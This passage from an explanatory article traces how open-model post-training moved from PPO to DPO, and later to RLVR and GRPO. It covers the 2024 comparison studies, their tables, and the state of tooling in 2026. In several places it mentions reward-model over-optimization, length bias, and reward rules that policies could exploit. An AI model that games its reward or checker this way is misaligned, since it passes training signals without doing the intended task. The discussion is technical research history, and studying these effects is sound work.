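Hyperparameter settings account for some of the delay. Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* described learning rates as low as 5 × 10⁻⁷, the rate Zephyr used, as "weird" but apparently necessary. It also discussed an Nvidia comparison in which PPO came out slightly ahead of DPO, and pointed out that the learning rate there, 9 × 10⁻⁶ or 18 times Zephyr's, was high for DPO. A typical rate for supervised fine-tuning would have been higher still, since Zephyr's own rate for that stage was 40 times its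 DPO rate. But the DPO paper's default of 10⁻⁶ was only twice Zephyr's rate, and AlpacaFarm's DPO model had matched PPO in simulation with the paper's usual β of 0.1, so a workable setup was not far from the published one. Zephyr's exact settings transferred easily once they were public. Tülu 2 used them unchanged and, according to Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, was the team's first 70-billion-parameter run to converge.

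The arrival of UltraFeedback fits the timing better, because Zephyr appeared in the same month. Lambert later credited the dataset with enabling much of the progress in open chat models. Its answers were far more varied than those in HH-RLHF, and it cost less to label because GPT-4 labeled it. UltraFeedback can explain why preference training took off in the autumn, but not why people chose DPO, since the data could also be used for reinforcement learning. *UltraFeedback* (2023) tested the data by training a reward model, then using that model for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. The reward model was more accurate than earlier open ones, which was the improvement that PPO projects had needed most.

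Evaluation by GPT-4 has the same limitation as an explanation. It made preference training look more effective and let small teams see progress within hours, but it would have done the same for PPO models trained on the same data. GPT-4 had rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and it then judged the models trained on those ratings. Lambert observed that such data favors text resembling the output of OpenAI's models, and that training on it makes answers longer. Ivison acknowledged in *Camels in a changing climate* (2023) that Tülu 2's scores might be inflated for this reason. Some of the quality was real, since visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, rated the 70B model level with a version of GPT-3.5 and above every other open model tested.

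Xwin-LM is evidence against the claim that outsiders could not make PPO work. Its developers trained it with PPO on AI-generated preferences. In the Tülu 2 comparison, the 70-billion-parameter version had an AlpacaEval win rate of 95.8%, against 95.1% for Tülu 2 with DPO, although Xwin-LM's answers were about 27% longer. By autumn 2023, PPO could produce an open model at the top of the AlpacaEval leaderboard.

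That leaves simplicity and cost to explain the choice of DPO over PPO, and both teams gave these reasons at the time. Better data and cheap AI judges explain more of the timing and the enthusiasm. Much of the testimony comes from Lambert, who worked on StackLLaMA, Zephyr and Tülu 2. He was well placed to know, but his accounts are not independent of one another. Neither team ran PPO on UltraFeedback, so their success shows that DPO was good enough to make the trouble of PPO seem unnecessary, but not that PPO would have produced a worse model.

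The Allen Institute kept using DPO even after it could run reinforcement learning at a far larger scale than the open projects of 2023 had attempted. Its *Tulu 3* (2024) trained models of up to 405 billion parameters with a DPO stage followed by reinforcement learning.

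## Later comparisons of PPO and DPO, and the return of online training

Neither Zephyr nor Tülu 2 was compared with a model trained with PPO on the same data, so DPO's success did not show whether the failures of 2023 were due to PPO itself or to how people had run it. In 2024, three teams trained models with both PPO and DPO. A team based mostly at Tsinghua University and another at the Allen Institute for AI found that PPO did better, though by very different margins. A team at Cohere got poor results from PPO and argued for a simpler method.

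### Repairing PPO one setting at a time

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) started from the contradiction that DPO models often led academic benchmarks even though ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO. They ran DeepSpeed-Chat's PPO implementation with a batch size of 64, then added three changes one after another. They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF dialogue and Code Llama 34B on competitive programming problems from APPS and CodeContests.

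| Model | HH-RLHF, average reward | APPS introductory problems, solved in 5 attempts | CodeContests, solved in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

The dialogue scores come from an OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training. Programming needed no reward model, because the reward could be based on whether a program passed the test cases. In the last row, the reference model's weights are slowly updated toward the policy's, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the original SFT model.

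In dialogue, the PPO code without the fixes already achieved about 94% of the final gain, but on introductory programming problems it cut the success rate by more than half. A team that tested its PPO code only on chat would have had little sign that anything was wrong. Xu and colleagues say the larger batch helped most, although on APPS, a programming benchmark, advantage normalization recovered more of the lost performance.

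The KL penalty mattered less here than it had for the Fudan group. On HH-RLHF, PPO scored 0.705 without a penalty and 0.720 with β = 0.05, but 0.629 with β = 0.2.

DPO depended more than PPO on the model it started from. On SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels answers for both safety and helpfulness, the team began with Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca's examples. After PPO, 99.5% of this model's answers were safe, compared with 55.4% after DPO. When the team first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's own safe answers, DPO reached 71.8%, and dropping pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised that to 80.8%. Repeated rounds of DPO on the policy's own new answers, labeled by a reward model, reached 99.9%, though the answers were less helpful than PPO's. This version of DPO needs sampling and a reward model, as PPO does, so it loses much of the simplicity that had made DPO attractive.

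Xu and colleagues also proved that every policy PPO can reach from a set of preference pairs minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss can't be reached by PPO. Suppose the reference model writes answers A and B half the time each and never writes C, and in the only preference pair, A beats B. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time has a DPO loss of zero because it never writes B. PPO can't reach that policy because its KL penalty is infinite for any policy that writes C. The proof assumes perfect optimization, and real language models don't give any text a probability of exactly zero, so it shows a weakness in the DPO loss but not how often that weakness matters.

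Direct comparisons in dialogue provide only modest evidence that PPO is better than DPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. Human judges preferred PPO's answer 45% of the time and DPO's 29%.

PPO did much better than DPO on code. When each model generated 1,000 programs per CodeContests problem and submitted ten, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems and the SFT model 15.2%. DPO solved none, and much of its output was meaningless. However, the two methods learned from very different data, since PPO got test results on its own programs for 16 passes, while DPO used correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset. PPO also needed a large model to improve on SFT. At 7 billion parameters, it solved 29.4% of the introductory APPS problems, slightly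 fewer than the SFT model's 30.0%.

### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison that the Tülu 2 paper had left for future work. They started every run from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model and changed one factor at a time. They tested the models on 11 benchmarks in six categories, from factual knowledge to safety, and the SFT model averaged 56.8.

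| Change | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback instead of HH-RLHF, both with DPO | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| PPO instead of DPO, both on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| 70B reward model instead of 13B | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| Extra math and coding prompts for PPO | 62.8 | 62.4 |

Data mattered most. On HH-RLHF, which many open projects relied on in 2023, DPO averaged 57.8 and PPO 57.9. On Stack Exchange votes, the kind of data behind StackLLaMA, DPO averaged 56.7 and PPO 57.3. These tests suggest that a team using either dataset would have gained at most 0.6 points by switching from DPO to PPO.

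Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on five datasets, and PPO did better on all of them, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. They noticed that PPO models were far more likely to work through a math problem step by step without being shown how. PPO also scored 2.3 points higher in safety, but that whole gain came from one dataset, votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, where DPO's safety score fell to 67.3 and PPO's to 79.4. On the other four datasets, the two methods were about equally safe.

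The 70B reward model was much better at picking answers. With best-of-16 sampling, it raised the SFT model's score by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the 13B reward model. Yet using it in PPO gave an average gain of only 0.6 points. The gain was much larger on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems, where accuracy rose from 46% to 62% when PPO used the 70B reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set.

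PPO was still slow and easily destabilized. It took three days on a 256-chip TPU cluster, plus about ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. Generating answers took more than 95% of PPO's training time. To reduce this, the team generated 512 answers at once and kept updating on 64 at a time. At first this severely destabilized training, because the value model learned too slowly to give reliable advantages for the later updates. Recomputing its predictions before each update solved the problem, and the run took 12 hours instead of 60, but the average score ended 0.6 points lower.

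They also trained their best model for three passes over the prompts to see when each skill peaked. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of the GPT-4-judged benchmark, kept rising. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked after one pass, and the ability to follow exact instructions peaked after half a pass. A team relying only on GPT-4-judged scores would have kept training while other skills declined.

### Whether RLHF needs PPO at all

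In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) questioned whether RLHF needs PPO's safeguards against unstable training. PPO's designers wanted to keep training stable when a policy starts untrained and a single large update can ruin it. RLHF starts from an SFT model, which has already learned a great deal. In the team's Llama model, after the first token of an answer, the most likely next token usually had about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 had more than 90%. With so few plausible choices at each step, updates should vary less, and PPO's safeguards may do more harm than good.

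Their experiments supported this. PPO's clip took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did not hurt. When they varied λ, reward was highest at λ = 1, where the advantages depend least on the value model's predictions, and fell with each lower value tested (0.95, 0.5 and 0).

The team proposed going back to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that can treat a whole answer as one action. The update follows

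(R(x, y) − b) × ∇ log π(y|x)

where R is the reward after the KL penalty, b is a baseline, and the last factor is the direction that makes the answer more likely. An answer that beats the baseline becomes more probable and one that falls short becomes less so. The simplest baseline is the average of all past rewards. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses a better one: it samples k answers to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the other k − 1. Neither version has a value model.

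GPT-4 judged the results against reference summaries or, for dialogue, against the preferred answers in HH-RLHF:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE, average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient with a value model | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
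| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The policy gradient row shows PPO with λ set to 1 and without the clip or probability ratio. On Llama, it beat full PPO by 20 points. Ahmadian and colleagues had found in a test that removing the clip made little difference, so λ is the most likely cause of the gap, but they do not report the λ used in their main PPO runs.

The PPO baseline in the last column also looks broken. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 61 for RLOO and 104 for DPO. PPO had made answers longer in nearly every other open attempt, and a policy that replies to requests for help with one short sentence will lose most comparisons whatever algorithm trained it. The 32-point gap between RLOO and PPO is therefore poor evidence of how well PPO can perform. The experiments with λ and the clip are better evidence because they change one thing at a time.

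### Why the studies disagree

The Allen Institute made a fourth comparison in late 2024 while developing Tülu 3. The team trained models with PPO and DPO on the same prompts and preference data, and PPO performed slightly worse. The team had trained its reward model once, without tuning it, and said that more tuning might well improve PPO's results.

| Study | λ for PPO | Rollouts per batch | PPO compared with DPO |
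|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 1 | 512 | Ahead, overwhelmingly on code |
| Ivison and colleagues | 0.95 | 64 | Ahead by 0.7 points on average |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Not given | 512, or 2,048 with Llama | Ahead by 1 point on summaries, behind by 10 and 30 in dialogue |
| *Tulu 3* | 0.95 | 224 | Slightly behind |

No single setting explains why these results differ. A batch size of 64 made PPO perform very badly on code for Xu and colleagues but worked well for Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute, perhaps because Ivison's team made only one update per batch.

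The studies also trained DPO differently. For the dialogue runs, Ahmadian and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, as DPO's creators recommend when another model wrote the pairs. Xu and colleagues' weakest DPO result came from a model that had not first been trained on the dataset's answers. The version of DPO can also change the outcome. In an early test on UltraFeedback, the Tülu 3 team's SFT model averaged 55.7. Neither PPO, at 55.5, nor ordinary DPO, at 55.2, improved on it. A DPO variant that divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length scored 57.3 with its best settings and 46.8 with its worst.

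The kind of reward explains more than any of this. PPO's overwhelming win over DPO came on programming problems, where tests determined the reward. When both methods learned from preference pairs, a sound PPO run usually scored close to DPO. PPO itself therefore probably didn't cause most of the failures in 2023. Its sensitivity to settings did make failure easier, though, and on preference data it needed far more compute than DPO for similar results. The Tülu 3 team's PPO runs took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one.

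### Rewards that a program can check

The Tülu 3 team used DPO for preferences and kept PPO for problems with answers that a program can check. It called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The objective is the one from RLHF with the reward model taken out:

R(x, y) = v(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here v is 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The team had about 30,000 prompts: 7,473 from GSM8K, 7,500 competition problems from MATH, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a short program can verify.

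PPO started from the finished DPO model. At 8 billion parameters, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6% and MATH from 42.0% to 43.7%. The average over all tests rose by only 0.4 points, and safety fell from 87.2 to 85.5. At 70 billion parameters, the average rose by 0.1 points. The 8B PPO run took 520 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for the DPO stage before it. The approach later became dominant despite these modest results.

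A learned reward model was still useful, but only for initializing the value model. Starting the value model from a general reward model gave better results than starting it from the DPO model, but adding the reward model's scores to the correctness reward made the results noisier and lowered GSM8K accuracy.

Much of what had been learned about PPO from the reproductions carried over. The team turned dropout off, normalized advantages and took 10 points off any answer without an end-of-text token. It also saw a different form of over-optimization. With a lower β, the policy moved further from its starting point, and its average score across all the tests usually dropped. The checker scored the arithmetic correctly but didn't measure anything else the model could do.

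### GRPO and the group baseline

The method that spread fastest dropped the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

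If the policy answers a math problem four times and gets it right once, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Answer | Reward | RLOO: average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| B | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.58 |

Within a group, GRPO and RLOO advantages differ only in scale, and here every GRPO advantage is 1.73 times the RLOO one. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes the advantage as GRPO's only difference from PPO. GRPO keeps PPO's clip and usually gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

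By the earlier arithmetic, PPO on a 7B model needs 252 GB of memory before activations. Removing the value model and replacing the reward model with a program cuts that to 126 GB, the same as DPO. Dropping the KL penalty as well removes the need for a reference model and lowers the total to 112 GB, the same as supervised fine-tuning. However, training without a value model requires more sampling, because one answer per question no longer gives a baseline.

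Researchers dropped the value model and the learned reward model in separate steps. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), DeepSeekMath's GRPO run still used a trained reward model. That run raised a 7B model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. DeepSeek later used GRPO for R1-Zero, the reasoning model that prompted much of the open work in 2025.

GRPO also has weaknesses. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) follows DAPO in using only groups that contain at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare results a lot of weight, so that one correct answer among 64 gets an advantage of 7.9.

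The usual GRPO objective also has a length bias. As given in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group, so each token of a wrong 100-token answer counts ten times as much as each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer. This gives the policy an incentive to make wrong answers longer. Answers grew longer in 2023 because reward models scored longer ones higher, but GRPO's averaging can have the same effect without a reward model. DAPO removes the incentive by averaging over all the tokens in the group together.

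### Plain PPO on long reasoning

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept PPO's value model, although the popularity of GRPO, which omits it, might suggest that the value model had been the problem with PPO. The team, from the company StepFun and Tsinghua University, trained Qwen2.5 base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters with PPO, without supervised fine-tuning. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the team used no KL penalty or entropy bonus.

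They used the same 32B base model as one of DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiments and scored higher on AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, in a tenth as many training steps. This doesn't necessarily mean they used a tenth of the compute, because steps can differ greatly in size. Each of their steps used 128 questions with 64 answers apiece, or 8,192 rollouts.

Two of their settings made this PPO much simpler than the name suggests. They set both γ and λ to 1, which reduces the advantage of a token to

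Aₜ = final reward − V(sₜ)

The value model's predictions for later tokens cancel out, so an error in one of them no longer affects the credit given to earlier tokens. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team also made exactly one policy update per batch, so the probability ratio is 1 and the clip never takes effect. The resulting update is close to the policy gradient that Ahmadian and colleagues had tested, a REINFORCE update with a learned baseline for each token. *CATPO* (2026) lists Open-Reasoner-Zero among the "REINFORCE style baselines", which fits the update, although the project did train a value model.

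This helps reconcile the result with VC-PPO, a 2025 method that Yuan, Yue and colleagues designed after standard PPO collapsed on long chains of reasoning. They blamed the collapse on initializing the value model from a reward model and on a λ too low for the final reward to reach early tokens. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, and at λ = 0.95 almost none of the final reward reaches the early ones. Hu and colleagues avoided both problems by initializing their value model from the base model with a random output layer and by setting λ = 1, which passes the full reward to every token.

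Even a perfect score from the checker doesn't show which step of a long solution was good. VAPO, another 2025 method, kept the value model to assign credit more finely, as *CATPO* notes. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) adopted VC-PPO's two main remedies, pretraining the value model and using λ = 1 for its targets, and found them insufficient. It proposes a value model that writes out its reasoning before predicting a reward. Other researchers avoid a value model by starting several new rollouts from the middle of an answer and counting how many succeed, which is accurate but requires even more sampling.

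The value model remained hard to train in 2025 and 2026, and generation remained the slow part. The Tülu 3 team gave generation its own GPUs so that it could run while the policy trained on slightly older answers. Where a program could check correctness, training no longer suffered from noisy labels or from reward models that favored backticks or long lists. However, Hu and colleagues dropped proofs and multiple-choice questions from their data because their rule could not grade them reliably. They also reported from early experiments that more complicated reward rules could leave room for exploitation. No rule can grade an ordinary chat answer, so training for chat still depends on preferences.

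### What open projects use in 2026

By 2026, GRPO and its variants had become the usual choice for training open models on checkable problems. Hugging Face released version 1.0 of TRL on 31 March 2026 with stable trainers for supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward modeling, RLOO and GRPO. The TRL documentation still marks PPO as experimental.

Hugging Face bases this judgment more on demand than on quality, promoting a method when enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. Much of the code for RLOO and GRPO is nearly identical, which makes the pair easy to maintain. The next candidates for promotion do not include PPO; they are KTO, another preference method, and several ways of training one model on another's output.

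PPO is still common elsewhere. Hugging Face compared TRL with eight other post-training tools in the same announcement. Of the nine, six offered PPO, six offered GRPO, and four offered both.

Projects now differ on whether to use the KL penalty. GRPO's standard formula includes it as a separate term in the loss, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* and *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* still include the term in the loss. Many projects with rule-based rewards leave it out. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* do so to encourage exploration, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it, and Hugging Face sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero in its recipe for GSPO, a variant of GRPO.

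*AgentMath* also raises the upper limit of the clip. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before further increases stop improving the training objective, but one with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012. A higher limit gives unlikely tokens more room to rise, and in reasoning those tokens sometimes lead to a new approach. With a checker in place of the reward model, these teams were looking for ways to let the policy change more, whereas the Fudan group in 2023 had looked for ways to limit its changes.

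Failed runs can look healthy. Hugging Face wrote in its announcement that people still judge training by rising reward curves and a few better-looking samples. It plans to have TRL issue warnings automatically, for instance when the rewards within a group are nearly identical and the advantages therefore no longer carry any information.
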